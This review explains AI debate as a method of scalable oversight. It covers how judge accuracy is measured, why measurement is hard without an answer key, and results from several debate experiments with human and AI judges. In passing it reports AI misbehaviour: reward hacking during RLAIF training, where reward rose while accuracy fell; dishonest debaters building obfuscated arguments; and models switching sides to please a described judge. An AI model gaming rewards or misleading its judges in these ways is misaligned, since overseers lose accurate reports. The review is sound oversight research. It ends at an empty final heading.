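# Measuring whether AI debate works on questions without an answer key

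## What does a debate experiment measure, and what is lost without an answer key?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks an answer after reading the arguments. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and is usually less capable or less informed than the debaters. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people or AI models check work they could not have done alone. A developer can use the judge's verdict to decide which answer to believe, or can train AI systems by rewarding the debater that wins.

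In most experiments, researchers take a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign each debater an answer to defend. The debaters write their arguments over a fixed number of rounds, and from the second round on each can attack the other's arguments. The judge then reads the transcript and gives a verdict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Both copies wrote at the same time in each round, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

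### Why a weaker judge might be enough

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In this zero-sum game, two debaters each chose an answer, possibly the same one, and took turns making short statements. A human then judged which debater had given the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They considered it an empirical question whether this claim holds in a particular setting.

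Their example is a choice of holiday, argued by two debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the final point, not every consideration for and against every destination. This assumes that a strong opponent would have raised a better objection if there were one. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can count the score once two professionals have played the game out.

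Irving and colleagues also gave the intuition a mathematical form. They replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one AI submits supporting evidence x and H checks it, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is some x that H accepts", which make up the class NP. If a second AI may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), "there is some x that H accepts whatever the reply". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect players can lead the same judge to the right answer on anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

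The theory ran into trouble because real debaters are not perfect players. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument that the opponent cannot efficiently refute. The paper's protocol avoids this problem for claims that do not depend on any one small piece of evidence. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice asserts that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she cites do not support it, so Bob can catch her by sampling a few. If she asserts that 50 papers out of 99 do, Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him win by pointing out how fragile her case is.

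All of this theory assumes that a correct answer exists. Li and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle that returns yes or no to any question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes scalable oversight as assuming that people's true preferences are encoded by a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI to compute.

### Judge accuracy

The first experiment needed no language. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. (The comparison is a little loose, since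 the classifier alone chose among ten digits and in the debate between two, though the liar got to pick the most deceptive digit.)

The 88.9% figure is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the answer key. An answer key is a set of answers that someone accepts as correct independently of the debate. Here, the key was the labels that came with the images. For n debates with verdicts v₁ … vₙ and correct answers k₁ … kₙ, judge accuracy is the number of debates in which vᵢ = kᵢ, divided by n.

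For example, a judge might read four debates about what a long contract permits and give the verdicts A, B, A, A. If a lawyer has worked out that the correct answers are A, B, B, A, three verdicts match and accuracy is 75%. Without the lawyer's answers, each correct answer could be A or B, so there are sixteen possible keys. The judge would score 100% under one of them, 75% under four, 50% under six, 25% under four and 0% under one. The verdicts alone rule out none of these keys, and a thousand more debates without a key would not help. This example also assumes that each question has a correct answer. If a question has none, kᵢ has no value, and the formula has nothing to compare the verdict with.

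In a recent study by Carro and colleagues, human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it, while judges who heard a single AI argue for one answer (a comparison condition called consultancy) did not improve. Without an answer key, the study could have shown only that some judges changed their minds.

The lack of an answer key is a bigger problem during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with rewards from a weaker AI judge. They kept the correct answers aside for evaluation. When the model had no opponent, its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its solutions fell. A developer without the answer key would have seen only the reward rising, and would not have known when to stop training. The paper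 lists trade-offs between values among the tasks where developers would face this problem.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains why debate is hard to test. Debate is for problems with no other source of truth, since anyone who had such a source would train AI systems on it directly. Without that source, nobody can measure whether a debate produced the correct answer.

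### What "no ground truth" can mean

People use the phrase "without an answer key" for quite different kinds of questions, and what would count as a successful debate depends on the kind. A controversial question can still have an answer key. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers debates on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges had strong prior beliefs, but the researchers could still measure accuracy because the claims had accepted answers.

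Some questions have an answer that nobody knows yet. A company may wonder whether a rival will match its price cut, and in a year it will know. Judge accuracy can be measured as usual on these questions, but only after the answer is known. Strategic questions are harder to score because they usually compare two courses of action, and the company tries only one. It may learn that cutting prices went badly without learning whether holding them would have gone worse. A sound verdict can also turn out wrong through bad luck, so a single resolved forecast is weak evidence of how well the judge did.

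Unsolved problems in science and mathematics are similar, except that no one knows when they will be answered. *UQ* (2025) presents AI "validators" for answers to such problems. The validators are designed mainly to rule out wrong answers, which is easier than confirming right ones. As a substitute for unsolved questions, the researchers tested them on hard exam questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, which have available answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) instead redefines a correct answer as one in which no adversary can produce a verified flaw within a fixed budget. Researchers can apply that definition today, but an answer may meet it because its critics were weak.

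Irving and Askell define the correct answer differently, as the one a person would give if they had learned to avoid their own biases, had access to all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. They call this end state reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry, the term comes from John Rawls, whose method starts from people's considered judgments about cases and looks for general principles to fit them. By Irving and Askell's standard, a debate succeeds if it moves the judge closer to the verdict they would reach after such reflection.

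Nobody can carry out the thought experiment, and Irving and Askell themselves doubt that its end state is well defined for actual humans. There may also be more than one end state. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) argues that philosophers have underestimated how hard it is for a community to converge on a few equilibria, even when each member reaches one. If so, each judge may need a separate answer key, and two judges who give opposite verdicts may both be correct.

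Some questions may have no single correct answer. For example, two ways of dividing a budget can both be reasonable. The judging can still go well or badly. A judge might form true beliefs about what each option would lead to and make a choice that fits the judge's own priorities, or might simply follow the more fluent debater. The judge might also decide that the question has no winner. The 2018 proposal allowed for this. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and Bob would have to show otherwise. An experiment that forces a choice between two answers cannot record a judgment that neither wins.

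### Where questions of value belong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral dilemmas in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* and noted that they could not compute judge accuracy. The reason depends on the nature of moral questions, which philosophers disagree about.

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, a moral dilemma has a correct answer, as an unsolved problem in mathematics does, and a verdict can be wrong even if every judge would endorse it after long reflection. Irving and Askell remark that good in this objective sense is not yet available as a target for training. A realist can still learn something from debates on factual questions, but this depends mainly on whether people get moral questions wrong for the same reasons that they get factual ones wrong,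 such as missing information or bias. If they do, there is some reason to expect that a protocol that corrects those faults on questions with an answer key will also help on questions without one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* entry sorts anti-realists into two groups. Some accept that moral properties exist but hold that they depend on minds. If they depend on what people would conclude on reflection, the verdict a fully informed person would reach is itself the right answer, whereas a realist would treat it only as evidence of the right answer. Other anti-realists deny that moral properties exist at all. Noncognitivists say that a moral judgment expresses something like an attitude and does not report a fact, so a verdict could be well informed or consistent but not accurate. Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie hold, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's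 *Objectivity* (2011) entry puts it, that moral claims can be true or false and are systematically false. This view does supply an answer key for claims about what is right, but every answer in it is "false", so it can't be used to score a debate.

Researchers can run an experiment without settling any of this, but they need to know which kind of success the result is evidence for. Few practical questions are purely about values, which makes the results easier to check. For example, a decision about whether to go to Bali may depend partly on whether an expedited passport takes two weeks. That is a factual question, and researchers can check judges' beliefs about each such fact separately.

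### How Irving and Askell proposed to check

Irving and Askell advised starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, then working up to harder and more value-laden ones. They say a useful test question should have a plausible wrong answer, the debaters should know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. The debaters' manner should not reveal who is lying.

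Their own informal trials show how awkward this is. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson who sat in misunderstood the question and picked the liar. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. But that question has no proven answer, so deciding that the judges were correct relied partly on expert opinion.

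One proposal for questions of value is to look for a partial source of truth. Economists sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, varying only whether the name sounded White or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Researchers could hold debates about such applicants. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves an interview, but most people agree that the name should not decide it. If a judge's verdict changes with the name, a researcher can tell that one of the two verdicts is wrong, even without knowing which.

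Irving and Askell also consider how to select good judges. Researchers could compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, with those of people who had more time to think, or with expert opinion. Ideally such filters would need no source of truth, but they add that researchers will need one at the experimental stage to find out whether a filter works. Their goals for these experiments are fairly modest. An experiment might give researchers 90% confidence that a form of debate favours the truth, and that finding might still not carry over to more advanced AI systems. A finding that one form is reliably better than another may be more likely to carry over. They worry most about an experiment that makes a method look sound when it is not.

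### Reliability and validity

A label-free metric is any measure of a debate protocol that researchers can compute without an answer key, such as agreement between judges. Researchers can assess such metrics for reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result, and validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its user wants to capture. A bathroom scale that shows 73 kilograms every morning for someone who weighs 70 is reliable, but its reading is not a valid measure of that person's weight. Even an accurate scale is a poor measure of how fit the person is.

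Debate metrics can fail in both of these ways. Ten judges may agree because each of them falls for the longer argument, just as a scale can consistently read three kilos heavy. A survey of how much the judges enjoyed the debate could be perfectly consistent and measure the wrong thing. But while a scale whose reading changes from one minute to the next is faulty, judges who disagree about how to divide a budget may simply have different priorities.

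Judge accuracy can rise for reasons other than good judging. Judges may already know the answer, which is why Carro and colleagues asked for a prior verdict, the answer a judge gives before reading any argument. The debater with the wrong answer may also be a bad liar. Accuracy no better than chance counts against that combination of judge, debaters and questions, but the cause may be as small as a misread question. High accuracy shows that the judge found the right answers against those debaters, but a more skilled liar might still have won. A correct verdict also does not settle everything that matters about oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can produce the right verdict from locally accurate statements and still leave the debaters free to choose what else the transcript conveys, including how the judge interprets the evidence.

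## What have debate experiments on subjective questions reported so far?

In 2025, Carro and colleagues ran debates on moral dilemmas to test the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Experiments with an answer key usually treat a debater as lying whenever it defends the wrong answer. But someone who believes a false claim is not lying, and may defend it as well as an opponent who is right. The researchers therefore asked whether AI models argue more persuasively for answers they already favour, which they could study without knowing which answers were correct.

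The researchers collected 250 moral dilemmas and 50 contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered each question five times, and its most frequent answer was taken as its prior view. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which one or more of the models was inconsistent, which left 145. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged every debate.

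In simultaneous debates, both debaters wrote at the same time. Each of the six pairs of models debated each question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each debate in two orders, which gave 24 verdicts per question. In sequential debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying in the same round, and there were 12 verdicts per question. In consultancy, each model argued alone for each answer while the judge asked questions, which gave eight verdicts per question.

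Before each sequential debate or consultancy, a model read a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's prior view, and then chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might read that the judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The description was false, since the researchers had told the real judge only to be objective. All four models abandoned their prior views much more often with such a description than without one.

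### Win rates and Elo ratings

In the simultaneous debates, o3's win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picked its answer, was 80% against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude. Each debater argued both sides of every question, so none could gain from defending easier answers.

The researchers also computed Elo ratings, a method from chess that combines a player's results against several opponents into one number. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). In the simultaneous debates, o3 was rated 110.7 and Gemini −88.3. With that 199-point gap, o3 should win about 76% of their debates, which is close to the 80% it won.

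Carro and colleagues tested whether prior views mattered by treating each model as two players, one arguing for its prior view and one arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their prior views, and consultants also won more often when they did so. The researchers take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

This interpretation has a problem. With only two answers, a debater arguing for its prior view can meet one arguing against its own only if both models favour the same answer. (If they favour different answers, either both argue for their own view or neither does.) So in every such contest, the debater arguing for its prior view was defending the answer that both models favoured. That answer may have been better supported, or the judge may have favoured it too, and either would raise the rating without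 anyone arguing more skilfully. A fairer test would keep the answer fixed and compare a debater that favours it with an equally strong debater that does not.

Even a clear difference in persuasiveness would not show how well the judge was doing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debaters' win rates and Elo ratings with judge accuracy on questions that have an answer key and describes the result as only weakly positive for debate.

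### Measures of quality that disagree

Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments in pairs. Each pair contained a model's argument for its prior view on a question and the same model's argument against that view. GPT-5-chat more often judged the argument against the prior view to be clearer, to be more relevant and to have better evidence.

The Elo ratings therefore suggest that models argue better for the answers they favour, while the comparisons suggest that they argue better against them. The researchers offer a possible explanation from human psychology, that lying takes effort and tends to produce longer, more elaborate accounts, but they are unsure whether it applies to AI models. The measures also differed in several ways. GPT-5-chat saw single arguments and rated qualities such as clarity, while Claude 3.5 Haiku read whole debates and decided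 which answer was right. If Haiku leaned towards the answers that the debaters favoured, a debater could have made the better argument and still lost. Either result alone would have seemed fairly clear, but there was no answer key to check them against.

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict using human raters. They ran 192 debates between 13 students and nine AI systems built from three models. The debates were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. They ranked the debaters in two ways. The first used formal rules, under which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing its own. For the second, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker.

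The nine AI systems took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking. Under the formal rules, five of the top ten were students, and the student who ranked first was fifteenth with the crowd. The crowd's two favorite AI systems ranked thirteenth and fourteenth under the formal rules.

The results don't clearly show that the crowd was swayed by polish while the formal rules rewarded logic, which is roughly how Robinson and colleagues interpret them. Each AI debater decided for itself whether it had conceded, so a model could avoid losing by never conceding. Individual raters agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although left-leaning and centrist raters produced almost the same overall ranking. The researchers also asked raters who was more persuasive, not which policy was better.

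### The second speaker's advantage

Each pair of models in the 2025 experiment held 290 sequential debates. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would win 160 or more only about 4% of the time. In every pair except o3 against Gemini, five of the six, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. Carro and colleagues point out that the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word.

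The effect of speaking order on verdicts shows a fault in the judging even without an answer key, because the right answer to a dilemma should not depend on who spoke last.

The size of the order effect is less certain because the first speaker also chose which side to argue. First speakers often gave up their prior view to suit the described judge, leaving the second speaker with the other side. When both models had the same prior view, the second speaker was then defending it, and the judge tended to pick answers that matched the speaker's prior view anyway. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would need to keep the sides fixed and change only who speaks first.

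Order can also matter when there is no judge. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had AI models debate 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models gave verdicts and reasons for up to four rounds, stopping when they agreed. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of disputes. When they took turns, they agreed within one round almost 90% of the time if Claude went first and about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did.

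GPT-4.1 seems to resist changing its verdict in one format but conform in the other. In the researchers' statistical model, its odds of choosing a verdict were about nine times higher for each model that had already given that verdict in the same round. The second speaker tended to adopt the earlier verdict here, whereas it tended to win over the judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment. High agreement between debaters may therefore reflect little more than speaking order.

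### Repeat consistency

Carro and colleagues also measured how often the judge chose the same answer across debates on the same question. They scored each question by the share of verdicts that went to the more common answer, so the lowest possible score was 50%. The average score was 77.7% in consultancy, 85.9% in sequential debates and 84.5% in simultaneous debates.

These figures are not directly comparable, because luck has more influence on a small number of verdicts. A judge who tossed a coin would average about 64% over the eight verdicts in consultancy, 61% over the twelve in sequential debates and 58% over the twenty-four in simultaneous ones. The consultancy figure is the closest to its chance level. Half of the consultants argued for each answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50%. This judge must therefore have rejected a good many of them.

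High consistency can be a good sign, because if one answer to a dilemma is better supported, a careful judge should find it whichever models are debating. But a judge that settled on an answer before reading the debate would also be consistent. Carro and colleagues lean towards this second explanation and infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, because the verdicts changed so little with the debaters and their styles.

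They did not measure those beliefs, though they could have asked Haiku for a verdict on each question before it read the debates. If Haiku had started on one side and consistently moved to the other after reading them, that would have been good evidence against their explanation. If its verdicts had stayed the same, the result would have been harder to interpret, since the initial verdicts might have been sound.

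The choice of questions makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart. The 145 questions included whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they do not have, and whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A careful debate judge and a closed-minded one would probably give the same verdict every time. Dropping the questions on which any debater wavered may also have removed many of the harder cases.

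*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that AI judges are hard to persuade. The researchers tested five models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions that divide people. The share of debates a judge called a tie depended mostly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models were debating. They conclude that a judge's stance is probably inherent in the model. This evidence is indirect, because a judge could call the same number of ties and still change its verdicts on individual questions.

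### What other experiments counted as success

Radharapu and colleagues measured success by the share of ties. Their questions ranged from moral dilemmas to whether parallel universes exist. Models often called a question debatable when they answered it directly, but usually picked a winner when they judged a debate about it. The researchers count this as a loss of neutrality. By their measure, a judge who called every debate a tie without reading it would get a perfect score. A tie can also mean different things, since two tastes in music may be equally reasonable, while parallel universes either exist or do not. The researchers accept that neutrality is not always the right response to disagreement.

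Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, measured success by whether debaters persuaded each other. They gave AI models personas that differed in age, country, politics and personality, then paired models that disagreed about a relationship dilemma and had them argue for up to five rounds. They recorded how often the pair reached agreement, how many turns it took, and how often each debater's original answer was the one they agreed on. Personas low in openness and agreeableness tended to do well on this last measure. A debater can evidently score highly by refusing to change its answer, much as it could avoid losing under Robinson and colleagues' rules.

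Other projects have used human responses as the standard. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for competitive policy debate and reports that expert coaches preferred its arguments and evidence. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares shifts in people's policy opinions after they talked to a single AI model with shifts in earlier deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue before giving their views.

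*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers almost 19,000 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to change someone's mind. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, apparently because they could supply more information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This suggests that a human judge might favour a debater for the amount it says, although the study did not test judged debates between AI systems.

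The 2025 experiment had a single AI judge, so these results don't show how people would have judged the debates. Human and AI judges can respond differently even when the correct answers are known. In their later study, Carro and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

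The 2025 experiment was also a weak test of oversight because the gap between judge and debaters was small. The debaters did better than Haiku on standard benchmarks, but they had no information that it lacked. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this and say a larger gap is hard to create for moral reasoning. It is not obvious what a debater would need to know about a dilemma to count as the expert.

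*LLM-judged policy debates*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, proposes measuring a debate's success by how far the judge's position moves, but it reports no results. An AI judge would state its position on a policy before the debate and after each of three rounds of evidence from the debaters, and could include a score from 0 to 100. The post assumes that AI models start from conventional wisdom but have already learned many of the expert findings that conflict with it, so a debate should force them to address the conflict. A judge that always ended at its starting position would fail by this measure but score 100% for repeat consistency.

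## What should judging with a debate be compared with?

Measuring how far a debate moves judges requires a baseline, and several are possible. Suppose 70% of judges pick answer A after reading a debate. They might have picked A just as often with no help, after hearing from one AI instead of two, after reading a plain summary of the facts, or after thinking for another ten minutes. Each comparison isolates a different part of the debate's effect.

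The simplest comparison is with unaided judgment. Researchers can ask each judge for a verdict before and after the debate, or they can have a separate group answer without a debate. Asking the same judges twice is more precise because it compares each judge with themselves, and judges differ in what they already know. But some will stick to the answer they just gave, and others will change it only because they have had longer to think. Using a separate group avoids both problems but takes more judges.

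In consultancy, a capable AI still helps the judge but has no opponent. Researchers normally run consultancies for both answers, so half of the consultants defend the wrong one.

A neutral briefing would give the judge the same facts as the debate, at the same length, from a writer who is not trying to win. If judges did equally well with the briefing, the debate probably helped by supplying information rather than by setting two sides against each other. Giving judges more time without help would show how much they gain just from thinking longer.

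### Early comparisons

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters and consultants could read. When people played those roles, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. If the two protocols were equally good, there would be a 4% chance of a gap at least this large (p = 0.04). When AI models played the roles, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. The researchers attribute this partly to the AI consultants being much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer. How much an opponent helps therefore depends on how well a lone consultant can mislead.

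*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* uses AI models as judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it did not reliably beat having the judge answer alone. When the debaters had an article the judge could not see, most judges did better with a debate than alone, but every judge did best when it read the article itself. When there was no hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself.

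The researchers suggest that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time. A judge who gets 80% of the questions right alone would fall to 50% by believing every consultant. Debate could easily beat consultancy and still leave the judge less accurate than they would be alone.

They also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is correct. The consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Open consultancy is closer to how people usually ask an AI for advice, so it is probably the more useful baseline for a developer deciding whether to add a second debater.

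### Human judges in the 2026 experiment

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and used 100 pairs of claims across ten scientific and technological topics. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true claim was that the government banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. The researchers wrote the claims from reliable sources, but no domain expert checked them.

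Each participant first chose between a true and a false statement about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who chose correctly and incorrectly. Participants then judged the specific claims, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and judged the claims again. The p-values below are corrected for the number of tests.

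| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then judged a related pair of claims | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then voted in threes | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then voted in threes, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

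Of the 92 people who read a debate and judged the same claims again, 19 switched from the wrong claim to the right one and four switched the other way. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right claim and 18 to the wrong one.

This is good evidence that the debate group improved, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished about nine points above it. Two equally good protocols would produce a final gap that size roughly a quarter of the time. The two groups' changes differed by more, about 19 points, and a simple uncorrected test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.03. But a group that starts below 50% on a two-way choice has probably had some bad luck, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean.

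The test on related claims was meant to show whether people had learned something general. For example, someone who read about the flight ban might then be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over, because these judges scored almost the same as those who answered about the claims in the debate. But their score was not clearly better than guessing, and the uncertainty range for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could have carried over fully or hardly at all.

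### Panels and confidence

The researchers formed the voting panels after the experiment by grouping people who had read the same debate into threes and taking the majority of the verdicts they had given alone. Individually, these 216 people gained 13 points from the debate, while the majority votes gained 19. Voting can be expected to exaggerate the gain somewhat, since a majority tends to do better than its average member when most members are right, and worse when most are wrong.

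Many of the same people discussed the claims after giving those verdicts. Among everyone who talked to other participants, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% with the debate (p = 0.118) and was 62.2% after the discussion (p = 1.0). Among people who talked to two AI judges, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% with the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither change was distinguishable from chance (both p = 1.0).

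Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9 after a debate and from 57.4 to 73.4 after a consultancy (both p < 0.001), so anyone who had only these ratings would have concluded that consultancy worked better. Within the debate conditions, though, more confident verdicts were right more often. Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those given with at least 85, a level only 27.6% of verdicts reached. People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more from it, but this difference could easily be chance (all p > 0.15).

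### AI judges in the same experiment

The researchers gave the same debates to eight AI judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, the models performed as follows.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
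| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). The three small models at the bottom of the table were very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first but only 42.4% when it came second.

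Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to gain. To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. Debate then helped Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%, p < 0.001) and GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%, p = 0.022), but not Claude, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judge both to respond from its assigned belief and to revise that belief if the arguments were strong enough. A model that stayed wrong may have been following the first instruction. The models' confidence in an answer also rose more when it fitted the assigned belief (10 points) than when it was correct (3.5 points; both p < 0.001).

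Panels of AI judges did little better. With three copies of Claude, neither simple nor weighted voting produced a clear gain (both p = 1.0), and requiring the judges to reach agreement through discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three (all p ≥ 0.24). Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006).

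The paper clearly shows that judges conform. Judges in the minority on a panel changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority (p < 0.001). In panels of three identical models, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to it only 17.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones, which would undercut the premise of debate. But the difference is not statistically clear (p = 0.55 after correction), and it was reversed in panels of mixed models. Mixing models clearly changed this pattern in panels of seven (p < 0.001) but not in panels of three (p = 0.21).

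### When an opponent helps

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that debate beat consultancy for every type of judge on contested factual claims, so the Claude result does not hold in general. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, which a computer can mark. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy acted as critic and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither copy had to defend an answer it disagreed with.

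The study compared judging with a debate against two baselines. In one, the judge saw only the proposed solution. In the other, a form of open consultancy, the judge also read the proposer's defence. Judges were scored on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models (all p < 0.01). For the other two, the differences were 1.4 points (p = 0.23) and −0.2 points (p = 0.93). In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic. One of these judges worked through the problem itself in 82% of the correct consultancy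 verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but in only 31% of the debate verdicts. The researchers acknowledge that, with five pairs, this explanation of why debate helped some pairs and not others is still a hypothesis.

The critic's first message accounted for nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference in one pair (p = 0.24) and lowered the score in another (p = 0.003).

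Debate's lead also depended heavily on the baseline. In one pair, Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with a stronger model and kept every transcript the same. The consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, the debate score barely changed, and debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Removing some sceptical instructions from the original judge's prompt cut the lead to 7.3. A large advantage over consultancy may therefore mean that the debate was good or that the researchers handicapped the judge in the baseline.

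### What remains without an answer key

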